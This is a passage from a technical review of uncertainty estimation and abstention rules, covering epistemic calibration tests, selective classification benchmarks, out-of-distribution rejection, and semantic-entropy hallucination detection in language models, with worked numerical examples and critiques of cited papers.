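| half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | yes | yes |

The table shows that the criterion can't check whether the reported epistemic uncertainty matches the members' actual error, though Hoarau presents it as such a check. A model that gave the same invented variance for every input would pass whenever its mean was calibrated.

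Hoarau's criterion is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because it groups inputs by their spread as well as their mean. The earlier classifier, with a confidence of 0.8 on all inputs, passed the ordinary test although it was right on 95% of familiar inputs and 65% of unfamiliar ones. If its confidence comes from an ensemble whose members disagree more on the unfamiliar inputs, the criterion separates the two groups, and confidence differs from accuracy by 15 points in each.

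### What spread can add to the mean

In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread contains no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. Hoarau states this as a theorem. It holds because the share of positive labels equals the mean in every group, whatever the spread, so two groups with the same mean have the same share.

Tempering by the spread can therefore improve a prediction only where the mean is miscalibrated given the spread. In the example with 95% and 65%, predictions improve when the confidence is lowered from 0.8 to 0.65 where the members disagree and raised to 0.95 where they agree. The mean is then calibrated given the spread, and any further tempering makes the predictions worse. For example, if answers with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, lowering their confidence to 0.7 raises the expected NLL from 0.500 to 0.526.

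The same goes for Chow's rule, which needs only the probability that the answer is right. In an epistemically calibrated model, that probability follows from the mean, so a separate threshold on the variance could only make the decisions worse. The clinic is different because the value of a referral depends on whether specialists could find out more, which can differ between two patients with the same mean. Such decisions depend on the variance, so it has to pass the test with paired labels.

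Hoarau also uses the theorem to answer Jiménez and colleagues, who argue that epistemic estimates are incomplete because they leave out bias. He considers the two positions compatible. In his view, bias makes it impossible to estimate epistemic uncertainty everywhere, but one can trust a model locally if it is epistemically calibrated. He notes that, unlike them, he measures the truth by the average label among inputs with the same output, not by the true probability of each input.

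That difference greatly weakens the reply. The ensemble that predicts 0.5 for every biased coin is epistemically calibrated, because half of all tosses come up heads. Yet its prediction is off by 0.49 for every coin, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. The bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe remains but averages out within the group.

### Measuring epistemic calibration

To apply the criterion, Hoarau defines the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE). The calculation sorts inputs into bins by the predictions of all members together. For each bin, it finds the average squared distance between the share of positive labels and each member's average prediction, then subtracts the average reported variance. EECE is the weighted average of the absolute values of these differences. With narrow bins, it approximates the average of (r − μ)², so an EECE of 0.01 corresponds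 to a gap of 10 percentage points between r and μ if every bin is equally far off.

He proves that EECE approaches the correct value as the numbers of data points, members and bins grow, but it can be badly wrong when the bins are wide. Suppose one member predicts 0.9 for one input and 0.1 for another, a second member predicts the reverse, and both inputs fall into the same bin. Each member's average in the bin is 0.5, but the reported variance is 0.16 for both inputs. If half the labels are positive, the mean prediction is perfectly calibrated, but EECE is 0.16. If 90% are positive, the mean prediction is off by 40 points, but EECE is zero.

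Narrow bins are hard to obtain because, as Hoarau acknowledges, the number of possible bins can grow exponentially with the number of ensemble members. In a test with ten members and 10,000 test points in two dimensions, about 200 bins worked best.

He first tried EECE on artificial data from two overlapping normal distributions. A Bayesian logistic regression, which suits such data because the best boundary is a straight line, was almost perfectly calibrated. A random forest's EECE fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, and rose almost tenfold as he corrupted the training inputs. These results are reasonable, but they don't show that EECE measures anything about the spread, because more data and less noise also improve the mean.

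For CIFAR-10, he compressed the images into a smaller set of features and ran ten tasks, each separating one class from the other nine. The EECE values were as follows (DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off weights instead of units):

| Method | EECE over the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00–0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00–0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.01 |
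| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.00 on nine tasks, 0.24 on trucks |
| Random forest | 0.03–0.04 |
| Distance to class centres | 0.05–0.08 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.08–0.09 |
| Likelihood-based score | 0.13–0.15 |

Bayesian logistic regression did as well as DropConnect on nine of the ten tasks, and its average is poor only because of the tenth, trucks. Hoarau concludes that it is poorly calibrated on complex data because it can draw only straight boundaries, but a failed fit on the trucks task seems a more likely explanation.

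Hoarau included the last three methods for illustration and expected them to do badly. They don't produce an ensemble, so he calculated their EECE by drawing artificial member predictions from a normal distribution with the reported variance. This step probably caused the high values. On handwritten digits, the likelihood-based score had an accuracy of at least 99% and an ordinary ECE of 1%, yet its EECE was 0.14 for every digit. The average of (r − μ)² can't exceed the average squared error of the predictions, which is at most about 0.02 for such an accurate and well-calibrated classifier. If he drew the artificial predictions separately for each input, averaging within a bin would remove most of their spread while the reported variance stayed the same, as in the example with two inputs.

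The random forest may have a similar problem. It had 100 trees, so each input was a point in 100 dimensions, and there were only 100 bins. The differences among the neural networks are too small after rounding to judge with much confidence which is best calibrated.

### Tests for sets of classifiers

Some researchers interpret an ensemble as a set of candidate probabilities, without claiming that its spread has any particular size. This set, called a credal set, contains every weighted average of the members' predictions. If three networks predict probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for an input, the set runs from 0.2 to 0.6. It is valid if it contains the true probability.

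*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests a necessary condition for a set of predicted probabilities to be valid. If the set contains the true probabilities for every input, some weighting of its members reproduces them, and the resulting predictions are calibrated. So if no weighting gives calibrated predictions, the set must exclude the true probabilities for at least one input.

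An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues can reject a valid set because it looks for one weighting to use on all inputs. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 for daytime photographs and 0.3 for night photographs. One network predicts 0.8 by day and 0.6 by night, and another predicts 0.5 by day and 0.3 by night. The true probability is always in the set, but matching it requires putting all the weight on the first network by day and all of it on the second by night, so no single weighting works for both.

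Jürgens and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the input. They train an additional neural network to choose the weights, using a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and then test whether the combined predictions are calibrated. To decide how large a calibration error could arise by chance, they repeatedly draw artificial labels from the combined predictions and recalculate the error. The test rejects the set if the error with the real labels is larger than almost all of these. The earlier test used randomly picked weights to decide how large an error could arise by chance, which could make the combination it had found look better calibrated than it was. They report that the new test rejects fewer valid sets and detects more invalid ones.

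Rejection means that the ensemble's range is too narrow or in the wrong place for some inputs. Passing the test is much weaker evidence. With two classes, an ensemble with one member that always predicts 0 and another that always predicts 1 has a range that contains every possible probability, so it is valid but useless. The ensemble that predicts 0.5 for every biased coin also passes because its predictions are calibrated, even though its range contains only 0.5 and the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Jürgens and colleagues designed the test for data with one label per input, which can't reveal this error.

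## What classifier experiments show about abstaining

An estimator that fails these tests can still be good enough for deciding when to abstain, depending on the rule that uses it. Suppose half of a classifier's inputs are familiar and half unfamiliar, and it gets 95% of the familiar ones right and 65% of the unfamiliar ones. With one estimator, its confidences are 0.95 and 0.65, which match its accuracy. With another, they are 0.99 and 0.95, which are too high but in the same order.

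If the classifier has to answer half of all inputs, it answers the familiar ones with either estimator and gets 5% of them wrong. Under Chow's rule with a loss of 0.1 for abstaining, it answers whenever its confidence is at least 0.9. With the correct confidences, it answers only the familiar inputs and loses 7.5 per 100 inputs (2.5 for errors and 5 for abstentions), while with the inflated confidences it answers everything and loses 20.

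A rule that answers a fixed share of inputs only needs confidences that rank the inputs correctly, while a rule that weighs wrong answers against abstentions needs correct probabilities, at least near its threshold. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that if the confidence is calibrated and the classifier abstains when it is below 1 − τ, its accuracy on the inputs it answers is at least 1 − τ. This is because that accuracy equals the average confidence on those inputs, and each of those confidences is at least 1 − τ.

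Both kinds of rule also need the score to behave the same way on the data the classifier sees in use. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rises from 50% to 90%, a classifier that must still answer half of all inputs has to answer many unfamiliar ones, and it gets 29% of its answers wrong. The guarantee for calibrated confidences can fail too. A classifier with a confidence of 0.8 on every input is calibrated on the original mixture, but it is right only 68% of the time on the new mixture.

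### Rescaling and reordering

Applying a strictly increasing function to a score, as temperature scaling does with two classes, keeps the inputs in the same order, so the error rate at each level of coverage stays the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) concludes that such calibration can't improve abstention at a fixed coverage. Calibration can do harm if the function has flat stretches. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a bin with one value, so the choice between inputs in that bin becomes random.

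Tempering by an epistemic score is different because the temperature varies between inputs. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.98 on one input and 0.90 on another. If the estimator sets a temperature of 2.14 for the first input and 1 for the second, the confidences become 0.86 and 0.90, which reverses their order. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier now abstains on the first input, even though it was originally more confident there.

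Abstaining helps only if the estimator is right about which input the classifier knows less about. If the classifier's true chance of being right on the first input is 0.86, abstaining reduces the expected loss from 0.14 to 0.10. If it is 0.98, abstaining raises the expected loss from 0.02 to 0.10. The estimator would have to be right in two thirds of such cases for abstaining to break even.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much a better ordering could help by comparing accuracy on answered inputs with that of a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the earlier example of ten answers with the sixth, eighth and tenth wrong, accuracy at 80% coverage is 75%, while a perfect ordering would reach 87.5%, a gap of 12.5 points. They bound the gap by a sum of five terms, which cover label noise, the classifier's shortfall from the best possible one, ranking errors,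 chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

They call this sum an error budget, but the terms overlap. Suppose a classifier is always right on half its inputs and right 60% of the time on the other half, where the labels are noisy. If it answers the noisy half first, its accuracy at 50% coverage is 60% and the gap is 40 points. The ranking term is 40 points, because answering the other half first would give 100% accuracy. The noise term is also 40 points, since it counts the noise among the answered inputs. The bound is therefore 80 points, although correcting the order alone would close the whole gap.

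The CIFAR-100 experiments used a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three but hardly changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, and larger networks had smaller gaps. The gap grew as the researchers corrupted the images more severely, and it was also larger on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data.

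They also suggest training another model to predict the classifier's mistakes, to find out whether a better order is possible. If this model can't predict them better than the classifier's own confidence does, little ranking error is left. Ensembles can remove such errors but take a lot of compute. In his thesis, Rabanser proposes a method that takes less, which combines the predictions of checkpoints saved during a single training run.

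*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested temperature scaling on a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background and defers uncertain pixels to a person. The uncertainty score was either the mutual information over 30 dropout passes or the variance over six flipped and rotated copies of the image. Temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.5% to 4.3% with dropout and from 3.5% to 3.9% with the copies. The AUROC for ranking wrong pixels above right ones stayed at 0.722 with dropout and 0.881 with the copies, and deferral did not improve.

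Maganti attributes the identical AUROC values to temperature scaling preserving order, but the reason is probably simpler. The temperature seems to act only on the averaged probability, while the score comes from differences between the passes, so the score would not have changed. The rise in ECE may be specific to this experiment, because only four images were available for fitting the temperature and ECE was already low.

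### Plain confidence against specialised scores

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that scores designed to detect errors usually don't beat the network's plain softmax confidence, even though they are meant to order predictions better. Researchers had developed these scores in separate fields, each with its own tests, and many had never been compared. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues ran the same tests on all of them, using six image datasets that covered familiar images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes, and entirely new classes.

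The main measure was selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Here are some results for convolutional networks. ConfidNet is an added network that predicts the probability of the true class, and Deep Gamblers trains the classifier to reserve part of its output for abstaining.

| Test images | Plain confidence | Confidence with dropout | ConfidNet | Largest logit | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
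| Wildlife, familiar | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Tissue slides, familiar | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 7.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 23.0% | 21.7% | 23.2% | 23.3% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes (TinyImageNet) | 32.1% | 31.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 29.1% |

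Jaeger and colleagues conclude that plain confidence, with or without dropout, was the best or close to the best score except on new classes. The tissue slides are a partial exception. Compared with plain confidence, ConfidNet halved the risk on familiar slides and lowered it slightly at the new hospital. But results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, and ConfidNet more than doubled the risk on wildlife photographs. Deep Gamblers had the lowest risk on familiar slides but the highest at the new hospital, so someone choosing a score by its results on familiar slides would have picked the worst one for the new hospital.

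Dropout could be unstable too. With a vision transformer, it made almost no difference on slides from familiar hospitals but raised the average risk at the new one from 6.3% to 30.4%. This measure depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order of its answers, so the increase alone doesn't show which got worse.

The Mahalanobis distance, tested with the same kind of transformer, helped mainly with new classes. For a CIFAR-100 network shown TinyImageNet pictures, it lowered the average risk from 25.5% to 22.2%. But it raised the risk from 7.0% to 15.8% on new subclasses and from 1.4% to 2.1% on familiar images. The tests with new classes left out mistakes on familiar images, which favours scores that only detect unfamiliar inputs.

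A better error detector doesn't always leave fewer errors among the answers a classifier gives. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence with dropout did, but dropout had a lower average risk because it also made the classifier more accurate.

Rounding had also put plain confidence at a disadvantage in some earlier comparisons. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class network gives a confidence of exactly 1 once its logits differ by more than about 17, so differences of 20 and 30 tie at the same confidence. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 82% of the test images had their confidence rounded to 1. Using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for ranking errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, also prevents many of these ties, so it can improve abstention for a reason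 unrelated to calibration.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently beat plain confidence across datasets covering a wide range of medical images. It warns against judging a score by its calibration or its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, because neither reliably predicts how well the score finds misclassified images.

### Different tasks, different estimators

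A larger comparison suggests why no score is best in every case. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) implemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. For methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, they tried up to 14 ways of turning it into a single score and used the best one for each task.

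On ImageNet, the methods came out in very different orders depending on the task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting mildly corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance best, DDU worst (AUROC 0.675) |
| Ranking errors on familiar images | most methods within 0.014 AUROC of plain confidence, evidential networks better, Mahalanobis worst |
| Accuracy averaged over all coverages | all but Mahalanobis above 0.91, few better than plain confidence |
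| Calibration (ECE) | Laplace approximation best, temperature scaling much better than plain confidence |

The Mahalanobis result calls for some caution because this version was tuned on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity. The evidential networks ranked errors better but were less accurate, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared methods at similar accuracy.

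How well a method ranked right answers above wrong ones was almost uncorrelated with its calibration (0.09) and had a slight negative correlation with how well it detected corrupted images (−0.25). A low ECE is therefore almost no evidence that an estimator ranks answers well. Average accuracy over all coverages mostly reflected the classifier's accuracy on all inputs (a correlation of 0.82).

The order of the methods on CIFAR-10 also differed substantially from that on ImageNet for nine of the 13 tasks. Corruption made the ranking of errors worse on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the ranking stayed almost constant for all methods except Mahalanobis, even as accuracy fell below 25%. Mucsányi and colleagues take the ImageNet result as evidence that the estimates remain trustworthy, perhaps because the training data cover so many kinds of images.

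That is too optimistic for abstention, because the error rate among the remaining answers also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a threshold makes the classifier abstain on 80% of its errors and 20% of its right answers, however corrupted the images are. At 78% accuracy, about 7% of the remaining answers are wrong. At 25% accuracy, 43% are wrong, even though the score separates right from wrong just as well. Someone who chose the threshold for a tolerable risk on clean images would get about six times that risk on heavily corrupted ones.

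Ranking measures can't detect wrong probabilities either. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object that the area under the risk–coverage curve doesn't penalise confidences that are all too high, as long as their order is right. They propose to calculate the loss under Chow's rule for every possible cost of abstaining and take a weighted average. If all costs from 0 to 1 count equally and there are many classes, the result works out as

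error rate + average of (c − confidence)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example at the start, the correct confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 score 0.34, and the inflated 0.99 and 0.95 score 0.38, although both have the same risk–coverage curve. For uses where a wrong answer would do severe harm, Estienne and colleagues recommend giving low abstention costs more weight, which makes confident mistakes count for more.

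### Total uncertainty and its epistemic part

An abstention rule for familiar data should use total uncertainty, because an answer can be wrong through noise as well as through ignorance. Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two classes. On one input, both members give the first class a probability of 0.5. On another, they give it 0.99 and 0.85. The mutual information is zero on the first input and 0.06 bits on the second, so a classifier that abstains by mutual information would answer the first input before the second. If the averaged probabilities are correct, its answer has a 50% chance of being wrong on the first input and an 8% chance on the second.

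Jaeger and colleagues calculated total entropy, its aleatoric part and mutual information from the same dropout passes. For the convolutional networks, mutual information gave a higher average risk than total entropy on five of the six familiar test sets and the same risk on the sixth. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the risk was 7.7% with mutual information and 7.2% with total entropy.

More surprisingly, mutual information generally did no better than total entropy on new classes, where gaps in the model's training should matter most. It was slightly better when the CIFAR-100 network was tested on house numbers or TinyImageNet pictures, but worse in most other cases. On new animals in the wildlife photographs, its average risk was 21.8%, compared with 17.5% for total entropy.

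One likely reason is that the two estimated parts hardly differ in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues could calculate both aleatoric and epistemic estimates from 12 methods on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. Plain entropy and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.15, so taking the two estimates from separate methods may distinguish noise from ignorance better than using a formula to split one method's output.

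Maganti added confidence to an epistemic score for retinal images by multiplying each pixel's uncertainty u by 1 − c, where c is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. With u = 0.05, a pixel with a vessel probability of 0.52 scores 0.048, and one with 0.92 scores 0.008. The results on 20 test images are below, and the last column gives the fall in the error rate among accepted pixels.

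| Uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, mutual information | fixed threshold on u | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Dropout, mutual information | threshold on u(1 − c) | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Flipped and rotated copies | fixed threshold on u | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Flipped and rotated copies | threshold on u(1 − c) | 12.1% | 55.1% |
| Flipped and rotated copies | most uncertain 25% of each image | 25.0% | 79.5% |

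With dropout, including the confidence nearly doubled the fall in the error rate and deferred a third as many pixels, but with the copies it made hardly any difference. Maganti concludes that the rule matters more than the estimator, but the largest fall in the table came from a rule for the copies that deferred about twice as many pixels as the other two. Maganti also doesn't test a rule that uses confidence alone, which would have been the natural baseline after Jaeger and colleagues' results.

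The epistemic part becomes useful when the classifier can do something besides answer or abstain, as with the clinic that could refer patients to specialists. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.3 for abstaining and 0.1 for a further test. If both members of an ensemble give a probability of 0.5 because the outcome is random, a test reveals nothing, and it is better to abstain at once. If one member gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, and a test shows which is right, the expected penalty is only 0.11 (0.1 for the test and 0.01 for the remaining chance of error).

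### When errors and foreign inputs are both costly

Unknown classes are the other case where confidence isn't enough. Suppose an image has a 95% chance of showing something other than a cat or a dog, a 4.9% chance of showing a dog and a 0.1% chance of showing a cat. A network trained only on cats and dogs estimates the chance that the image shows a dog, given that it shows one of the two. That chance is 4.9/5, or 0.98. The network would give the same confidence to a clear photograph of a dog. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a threshold on confidence can therefore make arbitrarily bad decisions when there is an unknown class.

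The best rule follows from comparing expected losses. Let an error on a familiar input cost 1, abstaining on a familiar input cost d, answering a foreign one cost b, and abstaining on a foreign one cost nothing. Write π for the share of foreign inputs, r(x) for the chance that the answer is wrong if x is familiar, and g(x) for the density ratio, which is how common x is among foreign inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones. Then

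answer if r(x) + b · π / (1 − π) · g(x) ≤ d

This rule becomes Chow's rule if foreign inputs carry no penalty (b = 0), and a threshold on the density ratio if only foreign inputs matter. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form.

With d = 0.1, b = 1 and π = 0.1, the weight on g(x) is 1/9:

| Confidence | r | g | r + g/9 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.131 | abstain |
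| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.091 | answer |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.127 | abstain |

Two separate thresholds are not enough, as the last input shows. Its chance of error and density ratio justify abstaining only when considered together.

In practice, π is often unknown and can change. *SCOD* states the problem without it. The classifier must answer at least a given share of familiar inputs while minimising a weighted sum of its selective risk on them and the share of foreign inputs it answers. The best score is again r(x) plus a constant times g(x), but the constant depends only on the chosen weight and the required share. The constant is 0.9 if the weighted sum gives both terms equal weight and the classifier must answer 90% of familiar inputs.

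Estimating g(x) is harder. *SCOD* proves that no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from familiar data alone if it has to work for every possible distribution of familiar and foreign inputs. This is because the foreign inputs could be foxes or lorries while the training photographs of cats and dogs stay the same, and the best rule is different in each case. Methods that use only familiar data therefore have to assume something about the foreign inputs, for example that they lie far from the training data.

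Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) is a practical approximation that needs only familiar data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from the observation that a score may confuse foreign inputs with misclassified familiar ones, because the classifier should reject both. It must not confuse right and wrong answers on familiar inputs. SIRC ranks inputs for rejection by

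(1 − confidence) · (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

where s is a second score that should be lower on foreign inputs, such as the total size of the network's features. The constants a and b (here a steepness, not a cost) come from familiar data. For ordinary values of s the second factor is close to 1, which leaves the order of familiar inputs almost unchanged. With a = 0 and b = 1, an input with confidence 0.90 and s = 3 gets a rejection score of 0.105, while one with confidence 0.98 and s = −3 gets 0.42. The more confident answer is now the first to go.

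In experiments with large image datasets and several convolutional networks, SIRC consistently matched or beat plain confidence, while existing detectors of foreign inputs did not. *SCOD* confirms that SIRC works well but shows that it isn't optimal, because it multiplies the two scores where the best rule adds them. At s = −3, an input with confidence 0.9999 gets a rejection score of only 0.002, so SIRC can still accept a very confident mistake on a foreign input. If the confidence has been rounded to exactly 1, no value of s can raise the rejection score. The additive rule rejects any input with a high enough density ratio, however confident the classifier is.

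*SCOD* proposes estimating the density ratio with the help of an unlabelled mixture, and this method did better than SIRC in the paper's tests. Part of that advantage should come from the mixture, since SIRC uses no information about the foreign inputs it will be given. Narasimhan and colleagues offer both options, one that combines existing scores using only familiar data and one that also learns from such a mixture.

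### Abstaining where the probability is unreliable

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) proposes withholding predictions whose probabilities can't be trusted, whereas all the rules above try to withhold wrong answers. A classifier and its selector are selectively calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies among the inputs that the selector accepts. A prediction of 0.5 for a fair coin passes this test, although Chow's rule with d = 0.1 would reject it. This suits a doctor who wants to combine the probability with other evidence, and so needs a well-calibrated probability more than a confident one.

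The paper illustrates the idea with inputs that either have or lack a certain feature. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when the feature is present, and its probabilities are off by a fixed amount when it is absent. If 80% of inputs have the feature and the probabilities are off by 15 points for the rest, the average calibration error is 3 points. Accepting only inputs with the feature reduces the error to zero at 80% coverage, which no single temperature could do.

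An epistemic score is a natural choice for such a selector, but it would have to distinguish ignorance from noise. The estimates of the two that Mucsányi and colleagues tested mostly rose and fell together, so a selector based on one of them could reject many ambiguous inputs whose probabilities were correct. If the selector works, one can still apply Chow's rule to the inputs it accepts, because their confidences are reliable enough to compare with the cost of abstaining.

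## Abstention in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and it can word the same answer in many ways. But as with a classifier, a separate score estimates whether the answer is right, and the system abstains unless the score passes a threshold.

A language model gives every text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that this number mixes uncertainty about the meaning with uncertainty about the wording. A model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris and still split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

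### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling, so that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, according to a second network trained to judge this.
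3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability and compute the entropy of the shares.

The shares can be simple counts, as in the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, so the method also works for models that don't reveal their token probabilities. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

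Other splits of ten answers give:

| Split | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 0.47 |
| 5-5 | 1.00 |
| 7-2-1 | 1.16 |
| 4-3-3 | 1.57 |
| ten different answers | 3.32 |

Entropy does not always rank answers in the order an abstention rule needs. If each answer's share of the samples matched its chance of being correct, the most common answer would be right 70% of the time with a 7-2-1 split and 50% of the time with a 5-5 split. A threshold on entropy would still release the 5-5 answer first, because that split has lower entropy. Chow's rule would use the largest share instead.

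The result also depends on the grouping. If the second network wrongly classifies two wordings as different in meaning and splits the group of seven into four and three, the entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.85 bits, although the model's answers haven't changed.

All the samples come from one model, so semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, like the softmax entropy of a single classifier. It misses mistakes that the model makes consistently, just as an ensemble misses mistakes that all its members share. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the answers form one group and the entropy is zero. Even a model that gives a particular wrong answer only 95% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 60% of cases. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to detecting "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

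### Wrong answers with zero entropy

The blind spot affects abstention more in some models than in others. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medicine (MedicalQA).

They used three entropy-based scores: semantic entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens, and a semantic entropy probe. The probe is a simple linear model that predicts from the language model's internal state whether semantic entropy will be high, which makes repeated sampling unnecessary.

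They then added a correctness probe. This is a logistic regression that reads the model's internal representation of the question and predicts whether the answer will be right. Because it learns from labelled answers, it can pick up that a model is often wrong about some kind of question even when its answers are consistent. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones was:

| Model | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy |
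|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 |

The two scores often disagreed about which answers were risky, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54.

Many questions had a semantic entropy of zero for Qwen, which answered some of them correctly and others wrongly. The correctness probe gave these questions a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier than the correct ones.

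Such ties limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose 40% of questions have zero entropy and the model gets 12% of them wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all of them, so selective risk can't fall below 12%. Softmax confidences that round to exactly 1 cause similar ties in image classifiers. More decimal places can break those ties, but ten identical answers contain no further information that could separate one question from another.

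Phillips and colleagues found a floor of this kind with Ministral on BioASQ, where no entropy-based score reduced the error rate to 15% at a useful level of coverage. Thresholds tuned for strict targets let through far more errors than intended, but adding the correctness probe brought the error rate closer to the target.

The researchers combined the entropy score and the probe's score with a second logistic regression. Averaged over the four models, the combination ranked errors better than entropy alone on all three datasets. In most cases it also lowered selective risk and narrowed the gap between the target error rate and the actual one. The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, where adding the probe did not reliably narrow that gap. MedicalQA was the hardest dataset, and the researchers think a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

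The reported gain is slightly inflated because Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same examples as the probe. They also describe the gain as needing only one pass through the language model, which is true for the token score and the entropy probe, but semantic entropy still requires sampling. The correctness probe reads only the question, so it would give the same score to a right and a wrong answer. Phillips and colleagues add that larger models may fail in other ways.

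### Questions with several right answers

High entropy can be misleading too. If someone asks a model to name a primary colour, ten answers might split 4-3-3 between red, blue and yellow. All ten are right, but the semantic entropy is 1.57 bits, higher than for the 7-2-1 split.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that, across uncertainty measures, the scores of correct responses rise when a question has several valid answers and overlap more with those of wrong responses. Underspecified questions have the opposite effect, because the model often picks one interpretation and answers consistently. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about the number of levels in a game, where both 256 (all levels) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising) are valid. A model that always answers 256 has zero entropy,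 although the user may have wanted 21.

*The Role of Ambiguity* found that mutual information did very badly, especially on AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have labelled the ambiguous questions. It should have helped, since it is meant to leave out variation that doesn't come from ignorance. The finding agrees with earlier work by Tomov and colleagues (2025) and with the results for image classifiers, where estimates of noise and ignorance mostly rose and fell together. A separate classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous did help, and its predictions often worked as well as the human labels, or better.

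### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to most of the field in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. They argue that the usual scores sort a model's outputs into clusters and measure how tight the clusters are, but tightness cannot show whether the main cluster is correct.

Semantic entropy explicitly groups sampled answers by meaning. Another family of methods builds a matrix of similarities between the answers and uses its eigenvalues to estimate the number of distinct meanings. With perfect similarities, the estimate would be 3 for ten answers split either 7-2-1 or 4-3-3 by meaning. It would be 1 for ten identical answers, whether they were right or wrong.

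The argument is less convincing for P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Chen and colleagues plot the model's internal states and find that high and low values of P(True) form separate clusters. But the model computes P(True) from those states, so we should expect some separation. A classifier trained on correctness labels could produce the same clusters, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exempt such classifiers from their critique, along with ensembles of separately trained models.

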